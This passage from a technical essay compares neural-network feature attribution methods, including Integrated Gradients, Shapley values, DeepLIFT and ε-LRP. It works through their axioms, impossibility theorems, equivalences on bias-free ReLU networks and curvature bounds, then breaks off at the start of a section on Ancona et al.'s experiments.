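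Lerma and Lucas construct a rule that follows a straight path when the features match and a curved path when they do not. They describe the curved paths as monotone, but some are not. On the path from (0, 0) to (1, 3), for example, the first feature dips below zero. Their conclusion still holds because monotone examples are easy to find. For two features, one such rule follows a straight path if both change by the same amount and otherwise moves the feature with the smaller change first. This rule satisfies all six axioms in the table above, but for min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) it gives (0, 1), while IG gives (1, 0).

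Lerma and Lucas call their own example artificial and see no reason to leave the straight line without a justification. One justification is to avoid noise that builds up along the line, which *Guided Integrated Gradients* (2021) does by adapting the path to the network. The method treats symmetric features equally as long as they keep equal values along the whole path. But it loses linearity because its path depends on the model, so the path for an ensemble may differ from the paths for its members.

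### The repaired versions

Lundstrom and colleagues repaired the first step with an axiom called non-decreasing positivity. If the output never falls as any feature moves from its baseline value towards its input value, no feature may get a negative attribution. This restores the condition assumed in cost sharing. A method satisfies completeness, linearity, Sensitivity(b) and non-decreasing positivity if and only if it is an average of monotone path methods.

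The proof starts by adding a linear function to the network. A smooth network has bounded slopes on a bounded region, so a steep enough linear function makes the sum non-decreasing. Friedman's theorem applies to the sum, and linearity then allows the linear part to be subtracted. The result extends to ReLU networks provided that the paths do not run along the kinks.

This narrows the choice, but the family is still large. It includes IG and the Shapley value, which is the average over the N! paths that move one feature at a time. *From Baselines to Transport Geodesics* (2026) proves that, for a fixed path, the path formula is the only one that satisfies a set of axioms, but the path itself must still be chosen.

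Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (preprint 2023; *Journal of Machine Learning Research* 2025) offer several ways to narrow the choice to one method. The simplest adds affine scale invariance, which requires attributions to stay the same when a feature's units change, for instance from Fahrenheit to Celsius, and the model changes accordingly. The "smaller change first" rule violates this axiom. If x₂ is measured in units three times as large, the input (1, 3) becomes (1, 1), the path becomes straight, and all the credit moves from x₂ to x₁.

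Symmetry and scale invariance together are enough to single out the straight-line path. If every feature differs from its baseline value, a change of units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. All features then have the same start and end values, so symmetry forces the path to be straight, and it stays straight when the units are converted back. The forum post *Interpretability* defends IG with a related argument from consistency under changes of coordinates, though it relies on Friedman's theorem.

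This version excludes the Shapley value by assumption, because it requires the method to use a single monotone path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify the restriction on the grounds that it reduces computation, which is a sensible reason to use a method but not to think its attributions are better. Their other characterizations drop the restriction but require other assumptions in its place.

| Candidates considered | Conditions that leave only IG | What excludes the Shapley value |
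|---|---|---|
| Methods using one monotone path | Symmetry preservation, affine scale invariance | The restriction to one path |
| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | Proportionality |
| All attribution methods | Completeness, linearity, Sensitivity(b), non-decreasing positivity, symmetric monotonicity | Symmetric monotonicity |
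| All attribution methods, on functions equal to their Taylor series near every point | A fixed rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation | The rule for products |

"All attribution methods" here means all methods that depend only on the function, the input and the baseline. This definition includes implementation invariance, so it excludes DeepLIFT.

Proportionality requires each feature's attribution to be proportional to its value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. For the saturating function from the first section, 1 − max(0, 1 − x₁ − x₂), IG gives ¼ and ¾ at (1, 3). The Shapley value gives ½ and ½, because either feature alone is enough to bring the output to 1. If the features are dollars from two investors, a split of one to three looks fair. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn admit that the axiom seems at first more natural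 for costs than for machine learning, and it is hard to say why it should hold for a patient's age and blood pressure.

Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the output is everywhere at least as sensitive to one feature as to another, the first gets at least as much attribution per unit of change. The comparison can also be between features in two different models. In the saturating function, the two slopes are equal everywhere, so the attributions per unit must be equal too. IG satisfies this requirement, giving ¼ per unit to each feature, but the Shapley value gives ½ per unit to x₁ and ⅙ to x₂.

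The last row comes close to assuming its conclusion. With a zero baseline, it requires credit for a product of powers to be proportional to the exponents, so for x₁¹⁰⁰ · x₂, x₁ gets 100/101 and x₂ gets 1/101. Continuity then extends this rule to other functions through their Taylor polynomials. The Shapley value splits the credit equally, which Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider naive given the structure of the function. But an equal split reflects the fact that the product is zero if either factor is zero.

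### The bottleneck and the missing ingredient

The disagreement is easiest to judge on min(x₁, x₂), again with baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Along the straight line between them, the features are α and 3α, so x₁ is always the smaller one and the output equals x₁. IG therefore attributes 1 to x₁ and 0 to x₂. The Shapley value depends only on the outputs with each feature either present or absent. The output is 1 with both features present and 0 otherwise, so each feature gets ½.

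The Shapley value is the only attribution method that satisfies the dummy, symmetry, completeness and linearity axioms, a result Sarpong and Commey trace to Shapley's 1953 paper. To prove this, list the model's output for every combination of present and absent features. Any such list is a weighted sum of simple lists, in which the output is 1 if all the features in some set are present and 0 otherwise. In a simple list, features outside the set get nothing by the dummy axiom, and those inside share the 1 equally by symmetry and completeness. By linearity, the attributions for any other list are the weighted sum of the attributions for its simple lists.

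So both methods are unique, but in different settings. Shapley's theorem covers methods that use only the outputs at the 2ᴺ combinations of input and baseline values. IG also uses outputs between these points. The function x₁ · x₂ / 3 has the same outputs as the minimum at all four combinations, so the two functions have the same Shapley values. IG gives (½, ½) for the product and (1, 0) for the minimum.

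The case for IG is that x₁ limits the output. At the actual input, any reduction in x₁ lowers the output, while x₂ could fall from 3 to 1 without changing it. Sundararajan and colleagues add that the Shapley value relies on mixtures of input and baseline, here (1, 0) and (0, 3). For an image, such a mixture is a photograph with scattered black pixels. The network may never have been trained on anything like it, and they suspect that this distorts the attributions. The points on IG's path are dimmed versions of the photograph, which are also unusual but still look like photographs.

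On the other hand, x₂ was necessary, because removing it entirely drops the output to zero, yet IG gives it no credit. IG is also unstable near this point. It gives everything to x₁ at (1, 1.01) and everything to x₂ at (1.01, 1), while the Shapley value stays at about ½ each. Lundstrom and colleagues prove that IG can be oversensitive to the input in this way when a network contains ReLU or max units. IG changes at a limited rate if the gradient does.

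IG is preferable for finding what currently limits the output, and Shapley values for finding what the output required. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt there is a single best method, and note that no cost-sharing method can have every desirable property.

### What a user can infer from complete attributions

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau et al., 2022; published in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in 2024) proves that complete and linear methods can fail badly at telling a user something about the model, even if they divide credit fairly. These methods include IG and the Shapley-based method SHAP.

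Suppose a user must choose between two hypotheses about how the model behaves near the input, such as whether the output rises or falls when a certain feature increases slightly. The user may apply any rule to the attributions, including a randomised one. Bilodeau and colleagues score the rule by adding its lowest probability of a correct answer among models where the first hypothesis is true to its lowest among models where the second is true. A person who ignores the attributions and answers "rises" with probability p is correct with probability p when the output rises and 1 − p when it falls, for a total of 1. They prove that no rule can achieve a total above 1.

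Besides completeness, this requires three things:

- The method must be linear in a narrower sense than the usual axiom. If the model is a sum of functions of one feature each, a feature's attribution must depend only on its own function.
- The class of possible models must be rich enough to contain models that agree near the input but differ farther away. Neural networks easily meet this condition.
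- The baseline must lie outside the neighbourhood that the question is about, at least in part if it is a distribution of baselines.

Two functions of one variable are enough to see why it works:

f(x) = x/2

g(x) = 2x − 3 · ReLU(x − 1)

The functions f and g are both 0 at the baseline 0 and 1 at the input 2, so every complete method must give the feature an attribution of 1 in both cases. But at 2, f is rising, while g is falling after its peak at 1. A rule that uses only the attribution answers "rises" with the same probability p for both functions, so it is right with probability p for f and 1 − p for g. With many features, linearity lets the same construction apply to one feature while the others stay unchanged.

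Completeness fixes only the total change in output from the baseline, and a flexible model can combine any total with any behaviour near the input. This matters because people use attributions to predict that behaviour. For example, a positive attribution to income in a loan applicant's score does not support the natural conclusion that more income would raise the score further. Bilodeau and colleagues extend their results to algorithmic recourse, which is advice on how to change a model's decision, and to finding spurious features.

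The theorem does not cover several cases. If the model is known to be linear, an attribution of 1 for a change of 2 in the feature means a slope of ½ everywhere. If the baseline is close to the input, the attribution describes the change in output over that short distance. Questions about the total change in output can also still be answered, because completeness requires the attributions to sum to it.

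Methods that are not complete also avoid this problem. Gradient × Input gives 1 for f and −2 for g, and the sign shows the direction. Although it failed two axioms in the previous section, it answers a question that IG cannot, because it measures the slope at the input, which is what the user wanted. DeepLIFT is complete and gives 1 for both functions, so it is no more help than IG.

The most direct solution is to run the model again. At x = 2.1, f returns 1.05 and g returns 0.9. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend defining the question first, and show that running the model repeatedly can then outperform more elaborate attribution methods.

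The word "can" in their main claim matters because the theorem concerns the worst models in a large class. It does not give the error rate on networks that people train in practice, where the direction of a feature's effect may often stay the same from the baseline to the input. Attributions also keep some value in principle. By Sensitivity(b), a non-zero IG attribution proves that the function depends on the feature somewhere, but a zero attribution does not prove that the function ignores the feature, because positive and negative slopes along the path may have cancelled.

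Attributions can also mislead someone whose question is about the data instead of the model. *Explainable AI needs formalization* lists IG, LRP and Shapley values among the methods that give importance to suppressor variables, which have no statistical association with the target. Suppose one microphone records a voice plus a background hum (x₁) and another records only the hum (x₂). The best model of the voice subtracts x₂ from x₁. With a zero baseline, all the methods compared here give the second recording an attribution of −x₂. This is correct, since the model uses the hum. But the hum has nothing to do with the voice, and the axioms don't prevent someone from wrongly inferring that it does.

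### Rankings that change with retraining

Bilodeau and colleagues consider what one can learn about a single fixed model, while Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) consider what happens when the model is retrained. In *The Attribution Impossibility*, they prove that when features are collinear, meaning strongly correlated, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. A ranking is "faithful" if it agrees with the model's attributions, whether or not those attributions are right. It is "stable" if it holds for every retrained model, and "complete" if it ranks every pair of features. "Complete" here does not mean that attributions sum to the change in output.

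The proof is a few lines long. Suppose income has a larger attribution than the ratio of debt to income in one trained model, and a smaller one in another. A complete ranking has to put one of the two features first, and a stable ranking has to keep the same order for both models, so a ranking that is both complete and stable contradicts the attributions in one of the models. Caraker and colleagues checked the theorem by computer in the proof language Lean.

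The main step is showing that such pairs of models exist. If two features play interchangeable roles in the data, swapping them inside a model produces another model that is equally accurate but ranks them in the opposite order. Correlation alone does not guarantee such a pair, because if one of two correlated features predicts the target much better, nearly every good model may rank it first. Still, unstable rankings seem to be common. Caraker and colleagues found them in 68% of 77 public datasets.

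Their remedy is to train many models, at least 25 for the most reliable results, and average the importance scores. Interchangeable features then receive equal scores. The averages describe what the training procedure tends to produce, which is useful to a scientist looking for important variables. They are less useful to a customer who was refused a loan by one particular model, because that model may have relied on one of the interchangeable features and hardly at all on the other.

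The earlier of the two impossibility results is about what follows when a method satisfies both completeness and linearity. Caraker and colleagues describe it as a proof that the two properties cannot coexist, but IG has both.

Implementation invariance, which applies only to networks that compute the same function, has caused similar confusion. In *Signal or noise?*, a study of networks that classify electrocardiograms, attribution maps from models trained with different random seeds had an average correlation of only 0.52. The study cites the axiom as a reason to expect better agreement, but two networks with similar accuracy may compute different functions, and their attributions may differ for that reason. The low correlation is a reason not to draw medical conclusions from one trained network, but it doesn't show that a method has broken the axiom.

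## When cheaper methods equal Integrated Gradients

The axioms cover all possible networks, but two methods that differ in general may still agree exactly on some kinds of network. On those networks, the method that needs less computation gives the same attributions. Ancona and colleagues found several such cases by rewriting ε-LRP and DeepLIFT as ordinary backward passes with one component changed.

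### One backward pass, several slopes

In an ordinary layer, unit j computes zⱼ = Σᵢ wᵢⱼxᵢ + bⱼ and outputs xⱼ = f(zⱼ). A small change in xᵢ changes xⱼ by wᵢⱼ · f′(zⱼ) times as much. The bias bⱼ is a constant, so it contributes no factor of its own, but it shifts zⱼ and so affects which slope applies. To get the derivative of the output with respect to an input feature, the chain rule multiplies these factors along each path from the feature to the output and adds up the paths:

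∂S/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths (product of the weights) · (product of the slopes f′(z))

Ancona and colleagues keep the weights and the paths but replace every slope f′(z) with another function, g(z):

∂ᵍS/∂xᵢ = Σ over paths (product of the weights) · (product of the factors g(z))

This modified chain rule works for fully connected, convolutional and recurrent layers, as long as no unit multiplies two signals together.

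Their Proposition 1 states that ε-LRP is the input times this modified derivative, with g(z) = f(z)/z. The proof works backwards from the output. Suppose that the relevance of every unit j in some layer is its activation times a multiplier, rⱼ = mⱼxⱼ. This holds at the target output, where the relevance is the score itself and the multiplier is 1. If ε is negligible, the ε rule passes the fraction xᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ of each rⱼ down to unit i. Since xⱼ = f(zⱼ), this gives

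rᵢ = Σⱼ mⱼ · f(zⱼ) · xᵢwᵢⱼ/zⱼ = xᵢ · Σⱼ mⱼ · wᵢⱼ · f(zⱼ)/zⱼ

The relevance of unit i is therefore also its activation times a multiplier. This multiplier is computed like a gradient, but with f(z)/z in place of the slope. Repeating this step down to the input proves the proposition.

The proof assumes that zⱼ includes the bias and that ε is too small to matter. Not every study of ε-LRP meets the second condition. For example, the benchmark in *Playing the network backward* (2026) uses ε = 0.5 and ε = 2. For an active ReLU, the factor is then z/(z + ε) instead of 1. With ε = 2, a unit with z = 2 passes on half of its relevance, and a unit needs z = 18 to pass on 90%. Results with such settings are weak evidence about the version of the method in Proposition 1.

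According to Proposition 2, DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule fits the same scheme, with g(z) = (f(z) − f(z′))/(z − z′), where z′ is the unit's input in the baseline run. This needs little proof because Shrikumar and colleagues already compute DeepLIFT's multipliers by multiplying the weights and ratios along each path and summing over all paths.

| Method | Factor at each nonlinearity | Multiplied by |
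|---|---|---|
| Gradient × Input | f′(z) | xᵢ |
| ε-LRP | f(z)/z | xᵢ |
| DeepLIFT (Rescale) | (f(z) − f(z′))/(z − z′) | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |
| Integrated Gradients | f′(z), with the whole sum over paths averaged along the line from baseline to input | xᵢ − x′ᵢ |

Deep-learning software already computes gradients, so a programmer can implement ε-LRP or DeepLIFT in a few lines of code by replacing the derivative of each nonlinearity, instead of writing a special backward rule for every type of layer.

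Max pooling, which passes on the largest of several values, needs separate treatment because the Rescale rule covers only functions of one input. Ancona and colleagues use its ordinary gradient, as DeepLIFT's public code did at the time, which adds an exception to DeepLIFT's completeness. For max(x₁, x₂) with baseline (0, 1) and input (2, 1), the output rises by 1, from 1 to 2, but x₁ gets an attribution of 2 and x₂ gets 0. The error arises because x₂ was the larger input at the baseline.

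### Where ε-LRP matches the other one-pass methods

For a ReLU, f(z)/z equals the slope, which is 1 when z is positive and 0 when z is negative. ε-LRP therefore equals Gradient × Input on any network whose only nonlinearities are ReLUs, which is the first half of Proposition 3. This holds even if the network has biases, because z already includes them.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues had already proved this result in *Not Just A Black Box* (2016), an early description of DeepLIFT. They followed the relevance through two consecutive layers and noticed that the middle unit's activation cancels, leaving only the weights. They stated the result for all piecewise linear activations, which is too broad. A ReLU capped at 1 is piecewise linear, but at z = 2 its slope is 0 while f(z)/z is ½. The slope and f(z)/z agree only if the function is two straight pieces meeting at the origin, as in the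 ReLU and the "leaky" ReLU, which has a small positive slope for negative inputs.

The second half of Proposition 3 states that ε-LRP equals DeepLIFT with a zero baseline if the network has no biases and every nonlinearity satisfies f(0) = 0, as ReLU and tanh do. An all-zero input then gives z′ = 0 and f(z′) = 0 at every unit, so DeepLIFT's ratio reduces to f(z)/z.

A 2017 example from Shrikumar and colleagues shows why this half cannot allow biases. The example is a single unit, ReLU(x − 10), with baseline 0. At x = 12 the output is 2. Gradient × Input and ε-LRP both give x an attribution of 12, and the remaining −10 goes to the bias. In DeepLIFT, the unit's input rises from −10 to 2 and its output from 0 to 2, so the ratio is 1/6 and the attribution is 12 · 1/6 = 2. IG also gives 2. Gradient × Input and ε-LRP are also discontinuous here, since their attribution jumps from 0 to 10 as x passes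 10, while the output rises gradually from 0.

Sarpong and Commey apply a condition from the second half of the proposition to the first half. They say that ε-LRP equals Gradient × Input only if the network has no biases. This is true of the version of LRP that leaves biases out of the denominator, but not of the version that Ancona and colleagues analysed.

### Why ε-LRP fails with sigmoid units

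The ratio f(z)/z stays bounded for a ReLU or a tanh, but it grows without limit near z = 0 if the function is above zero there. The sigmoid equals ½ at z = 0, so near that point the ratio divides about ½ by an arbitrarily small number. Softplus, a smooth version of the ReLU defined as ln(1 + eᶻ), has the same problem.

| Nonlinearity | z | Slope f′(z) | ε-LRP: f(z)/z | DeepLIFT with z′ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
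| ReLU | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tanh | 2 | 0.07 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| Sigmoid | 2 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.19 |
| Sigmoid | 0.01 | 0.25 | 50.2 | 0.25 |
| Sigmoid | −0.01 | 0.25 | −49.8 | 0.25 |
| Softplus | 0.01 | 0.50 | 69.8 | 0.50 |

At z = 0.01, the ratio for the sigmoid is about 200 times the slope. At z = −0.01, the ratio is almost as large but negative, even though the sigmoid's slope is positive everywhere.

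Suppose a sigmoid unit with no bias adds two features, x₁ = 5 and x₂ = −4.99. Its input is 0.01 and its output is 0.5025. ε-LRP gives the features about 251.2 and −250.7, which add up to 0.5025, but each is hundreds of times larger in magnitude than anything the unit can output. With a zero baseline, IG and DeepLIFT both give about 1.25 and −1.2475, which add up to 0.0025, the actual change from the baseline output of 0.5.

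Ancona and colleagues found that ε-LRP produced no meaningful maps on networks with sigmoid or softplus units and that it concentrated the attributions on a few features. They only speculate that the large ratios are the cause, but the arithmetic makes this very plausible, especially because a deep network multiplies several such ratios along each path.

The constant ε keeps the denominator at least ε away from zero, so the ratio for a sigmoid cannot exceed roughly 0.5/ε, but the largest attributions then depend on a number chosen for numerical convenience. The paper's sample code also adds ε without matching its sign to that of z, which only moves the division by zero from z = 0 to z = −ε.

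Relevance scores in this form of LRP do not explode with tanh, although *A Human-Centered Validation of the Explainability-Performance Coefficient* (2026) lists it beside the sigmoid as a problem case. As z approaches zero, tanh(z)/z approaches 1, the slope at the origin, and it never exceeds 1. If f(0) = 0, then f(z)/z is the average slope between 0 and z. For tanh, ε-LRP therefore differs from Gradient × Input, but the difference is sensible. At z = 2 the unit is nearly saturated, and its slope of 0.07 badly understates how much its output has risen.

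### Why DeepLIFT only approximates Integrated Gradients

DeepLIFT's ratio is also an average slope, taken between z′ and z. IG averages slopes too, so it is natural to ask whether the two methods are the same. With one hidden layer and a linear output they are, although Ancona and colleagues do not mention this case. As the input moves along the straight line from the baseline, each hidden unit's input is a weighted sum of the features, so it moves from z′ to z at a constant speed. The average slope along the way is

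∫₀¹ f′(z′ + α(z − z′)) dα = (f(z) − f(z′))/(z − z′)

When each path through the network contains only one nonlinearity, Integrated Gradients averages only that nonlinearity's slope between the baseline and the input. This average is the factor DeepLIFT uses, so the two methods give identical attributions for any nonlinearity, with or without biases.

With two hidden layers, each path contains two slopes. IG multiplies them at every point of the line and then averages the products, while DeepLIFT averages each slope separately and then multiplies the averages. Suppose each ReLU on a path is active for half of the line, so its average slope is ½. DeepLIFT's product is then ¼, whereas IG's average is ½ if both ReLUs are active on the same half and 0 if they are active on opposite halves.

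Deeper units cause a second discrepancy because their inputs depend on other nonlinearities. As the network's input moves along the line, a deeper unit's input may change faster, stop changing or reverse direction. DeepLIFT uses only the values at the two ends of the line, so its ratio for that unit may differ from the average slope along the line.

In a network with a single input feature, these errors cancel because both methods satisfy completeness and so attribute the whole change in output to that feature. With several features, completeness fixes only the total, so DeepLIFT can divide it differently from IG, as it did on one of the two equivalent networks used earlier to test implementation invariance.

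Ancona and colleagues do not prove that DeepLIFT equals IG, nor do they bound the difference between them. They call DeepLIFT a good approximation on the basis of experiments. Sarpong and Commey cite the same paper for the claim that the two methods become equivalent when the input is very close to the baseline. This is true for smooth networks, because the slopes hardly change over a short distance and both methods reduce to the gradient times the change in the input. But Occlusion-1 and the Shapley value reduce to the same product, so the equivalence is not specific to DeepLIFT. It also does not cover a photograph with a black image as its baseline, because the two are not close.

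### Units that multiply signals

The modified chain rule does not cover units that multiply two signals, which many networks contain. A long short-term memory network (LSTM), which processes text word by word, controls its memory with gates that multiply a signal by a number between 0 and 1. The attention layers of transformers also multiply signals and need separate rules.

Ancona and colleagues illustrate the problem with the function

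h(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − 1) · ReLU(x₂)

With baseline (0, 0) and input (2, 1), the output rises from 0 to 1. Along the straight line the features are 2α and α, and the first ReLU becomes active at α = ½. Before that point both derivatives are zero. After it, the derivative with respect to x₁ is α, the value of the other factor, and the derivative with respect to x₂ is 2α − 1. The IG attributions are

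R₁ = 2 · ∫ α dα from ½ to 1 = 0.75

R₂ = 1 · ∫ (2α − 1) dα from ½ to 1 = 0.25

They add up to 1, as they should.

In DeepLIFT, the input of the first ReLU rises from −1 to 1 and its output from 0 to 1, so its ratio is ½. The ratio of the second ReLU is 1. If the multiplication keeps its ordinary derivative, the multiplier for each factor is the final value of the other, which is 1. The attributions are 2 · ½ · 1 = 1 for x₁ and 1 · 1 · 1 = 1 for x₂. They add up to 2, twice the change in output, because DeepLIFT counts the joint effect of the two signals twice, once for each signal. Gradient × Input is even further off, with attributions of 2 and 1, which add up to 3.

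In the 2016 preprint, Shrikumar and colleagues had already proposed a remedy, which splits the change in a product a · b into three parts: the change in a times the baseline value of b, the change in b times the baseline value of a, and the product of the two changes. It divides the third part equally between a and b. The multiplier for a is then the midpoint between b's baseline and actual values. In the example, each feature gets ½, and completeness holds again. These are also the Shapley values, since h is zero when either feature is at its baseline. They differ from the IG attributions of 0.75 and 0.25, so restoring completeness does not make DeepLIFT equal to IG.

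LRP also needs a special rule for products. Ancona and colleagues cite a study that applied an adjusted ε-LRP to LSTMs with interesting results, but such rules do not fit the modified chain rule and need custom code.

Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, compare more broadly how methods handle joint effects. They expand a model's output around the baseline as a Taylor series and separate the terms that contain one feature from those that contain several. Each of the fourteen methods can then be described as a way of dividing these terms among the features. In one example, the score for "study room" is 3 · book + 2 · desk · lamp · book, where each variable is 1 if the object is present. The Shapley value gives the book 3 + ⅔ because it splits the joint term equally among the three objects. Occlusion-1 gives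 the book 3 + 2 and the desk and lamp 2 each, so it counts the joint term three times.

Deng and colleagues conclude that the Shapley value, IG and DeepLIFT with the Rescale rule all allocate these effects fairly, meaning that every effect goes entirely to the features that produce it. This cannot be true of DeepLIFT applied to whole networks, because DeepLIFT can give non-zero attributions when the output is always zero and there are no effects to allocate. The claim is more plausible for a single step between neighbouring layers. Their analysis also needs a smooth function, so they use softplus networks as a stand-in for ReLU networks.

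### Networks without biases

If a deep network has only ReLU nonlinearities and no biases, all four gradient-based methods (Gradient × Input, ε-LRP, DeepLIFT and IG) give exactly the same attributions for a zero baseline.

To see why, multiply the input by a positive number α. Without biases, the input of every unit in the first layer is also multiplied by α. This does not change its sign, so the same ReLUs are active and their outputs are multiplied by α too. The same argument applies to each later layer, which gives

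S(αx) = α · S(x)

A function with this property is called homogeneous. Every point on the line from a zero baseline to x has the form αx, so the same units are active all along the line and the gradient is constant. The average gradient therefore equals the gradient at the input, so IG equals Gradient × Input. The other two equalities follow from Proposition 3, which states that ε-LRP equals Gradient × Input on ReLU networks and equals DeepLIFT on networks without biases.

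On these networks, Gradient × Input is complete and satisfies every other axiom that IG satisfies. The earlier counterexample, 1 − ReLU(1 − x), needs biases, so these networks cannot produce it. Without biases, a network's output changes linearly as the input grows from zero, so it cannot saturate as that function does.

The four gradient-based methods can agree even when the network is nonlinear, but methods that set features to zero can give different results. For example, a ReLU network without biases can compute the minimum of two numbers as x₁ − ReLU(x₁ − x₂). At (1, 3), the four methods give all the credit to x₁, whereas Occlusion-1 gives each feature 1 and the Shapley value gives each ½. The four methods perform the same calculation on such a network, so four identical maps are no stronger evidence than one.

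Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2021), in *Fast Axiomatic Attribution for Neural Networks*, turned this into a practical method. They remove the biases from a standard architecture before training, then compute IG with a single forward and backward pass. This works with ReLUs and leaky ReLUs, average and max pooling, and skip connections, which carry a signal past one or more layers. They also prove, more generally, that if multiplying the input by α multiplies the output by αᵏ, for some k of at least 1, then IG is Gradient × Input divided by k. For example, the product x₁ · x₂ has k = 2, so at (1, 1) IG gives each feature ½, half of the 1 that Gradient × Input gives.

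They measured the drawback on ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories. Top-5 accuracy is the share of images whose correct category is among the five the network scores highest. The difference from IG is the average gap between the one-pass attribution and the IG attribution, as a percentage of the IG attribution.

| Network | Top-5 accuracy with biases | Top-5 accuracy without biases | Difference from IG with biases | Difference from IG without biases |
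|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet | 79.21% | 78.54% | 79.0% | 1.2% |
| VGG16 | 90.44% | 90.25% | 97.8% | 0.4% |
| ResNet-50 | 92.56% | 91.12% | 93.8% | 0.0% |

Removing the biases lowered accuracy by 0.2 to 1.4 percentage points. Hesse and colleagues attribute the small remaining differences from IG to the numerical approximation of the integral. The ResNet-50 was a variant designed to train without normalisation layers, which are common in image networks and often add constants of their own. The accuracy figures therefore don't show how much accuracy a standard ResNet would lose if it were converted.

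In ordinary networks, which have biases, Gradient × Input differed from IG by 79% to 98%, although the biases made little difference to accuracy. This measure probably exaggerates the visible difference, because a pixel whose IG attribution is close to zero can show a very large percentage error. Still, it isn't safe to assume that a network with biases behaves roughly like one without them.

Hesse and colleagues mainly use their method in training. A developer can penalise a network whenever its attributions have some unwanted property, such as showing that it relies on a feature it should ignore. This requires new attributions at every training step, which makes training with IG very slow. They compared their method with expected gradients, the variant that averages over baselines from a dataset. On ResNet-50, a training step took 0.0086 seconds with their one-pass method and 1.12 seconds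 with expected gradients using 32 baseline samples, about 130 times as long. They also trained small networks to predict from 118 medical attributes whether a person would be alive ten years later, with a penalty that favoured relying on few attributes. Expected gradients needed about 32 samples to match the one-pass method and did slightly better with more.

Removing biases also changes how the network behaves. Without them, lowering an image's contrast, which multiplies its normalised pixel values by a number below 1, leaves the order of the class scores unchanged. AlexNet's accuracy dropped sharply as the contrast fell, while the accuracy of the version without biases stayed the same. But the output of a network without biases is always zero for an all-zero input, and the baseline has to be zero even where another would suit the task better. Hesse and colleagues advise checking first whether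 a given model can do without biases. The method also doesn't help explain an existing network with biases, because the retrained network is a different model and may make its predictions differently.

### A bound from curvature

In *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025) examine how far any method that satisfies completeness, linearity and Sensitivity(b) can depart from a gradient-based formula when the model has continuous second derivatives. They choose a point x₀ and split the model into a constant, a linear function whose slopes are the model's gradient at x₀, and a remainder that contains all the curvature.

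The axioms determine the attributions for the first two parts. The constant depends on no feature, so Sensitivity(b) makes its attributions zero. In the linear part, linearity lets one treat each feature separately, and completeness and Sensitivity(b) then give each feature its slope times its change from the baseline. This leaves

Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∂S(x₀)/∂xᵢ + (attribution of the remainder)

If x₀ is the input and the baseline is zero, the first term is Gradient × Input. For features scaled to lie between 0 and 1, Taimeskhanov and Garreau prove that the attributions of the remainder, taken together as a vector, have a length of at most

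L · d · M / 2

Here d is the number of features and M is the model's largest curvature in that range, measured by the norm of its matrix of second derivatives. L is a constant of the attribution method such that, if two models' outputs never differ by more than δ, their attributions differ by at most L · δ. A linear model has M = 0, so every such method gives it the same attributions.

The bound is very loose in high dimensions. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 features, so with L = 1 the bound is about 75,000 times the curvature. Even a curvature of 0.01 would allow a difference of about 750, far more than the usual size of a class score. The factor d comes from the squared distance between opposite corners of the input range, which is the worst case rather than the typical one. A smaller L would tighten the bound, but completeness rules out any value below 2/√d, so the bound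 always grows at least as fast as √d.

IG does not even meet the condition on L. For example, the function 0.001 · sin(k(x₁ − x₂)) never exceeds 0.001 in size. With baseline (0, 0) and input (1, 1), its partial derivatives are 0.001k and −0.001k everywhere on the diagonal between them, so these are also the IG attributions. When k is one million, they are 1,000 and −1,000. No fixed L works for every k, so the theorem as stated does not apply to IG.

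A direct calculation, which is not in the paper, gives a better bound for IG. Halfway along the line, the gradient can differ from the gradient at the input by at most M times half the distance from the baseline, and the average over the whole line obeys the same limit. For features between 0 and 1, the difference between IG and the gradient at the input times the change from the baseline is therefore at most

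√d · M / 2

For the image above, this bound is about 194 times the curvature instead of 75,000 times. No smaller bound holds in general, because some quadratic functions reach this one exactly.

Neither bound is useful for ReLU networks, which have no curvature within each linear region and an abrupt change of slope at each boundary. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest smoothing the network slightly and then letting the smoothed version approach the original, but as it does, the curvature at the boundaries grows without limit, and so does the bound. The theorem doesn't cover DeepLIFT either, because DeepLIFT violates Sensitivity(b).

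Taimeskhanov and Garreau take their result to mean that the axioms are too restrictive, because the axioms push all methods towards Gradient × Input. Their own framework keeps only linearity. The result supports their view for models that are nearly linear over the whole range of inputs. But for the image classifiers with biases that Hesse and colleagues tested, IG satisfied all these axioms and was still far from Gradient × Input.

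## The experiments of Ancona et al.

The algebra doesn't prove that DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients give equal attributions on a deep network with biases, nor does it bound the difference between them. Ancona and colleagues therefore compared the methods experimentally on twelve networks that classify images or text. They had no correct attributions to compare the results with, so they needed another measure of quality, which they arrived at by studying a single handwritten digit.

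### A handwritten zero

The digit was a zero from MNIST, and the network was a convolutional network (CNN) with sigmoid units. A CNN applies the same small filters all over the image. IG gave high attributions to the empty space inside the zero, while Occlusion-1 did not. IG's map may seem better, because a hole in the middle is a good clue that the digit is a zero. To check, Ancona and colleagues set pixels to zero one at a time, starting with the highest attribution, and recorded how the output for the target class changed. The output changed faster at first in Occlusion-1's order, but after about 20 pixels it had changed more in IG's order.

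Ancona et al. explain that Occlusion-1 describes the role of each pixel alone, while IG better captures the effect of many pixels together. Removing one pixel in the hole may hardly change the score while its neighbours remain, but removing many of them lowers it. The saturating function in the first section's worked example behaves the same way, since removing either feature alone leaves the output at 1 but removing both lowers it to 0.

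The paper does not discuss how its choice of baseline affects this example. A pixel value of zero is mid-grey on the paper's scale, so "removing" the pixels in the digit's hole fills it with grey and makes the digit look less like a zero. If the baseline had been the background colour, IG would have given every pixel in the hole exactly zero attribution, and the two maps would not have differed there. The distinction between single pixels and groups still holds, but the score falls partly because grey has been added to the image.

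### Sensitivity-n

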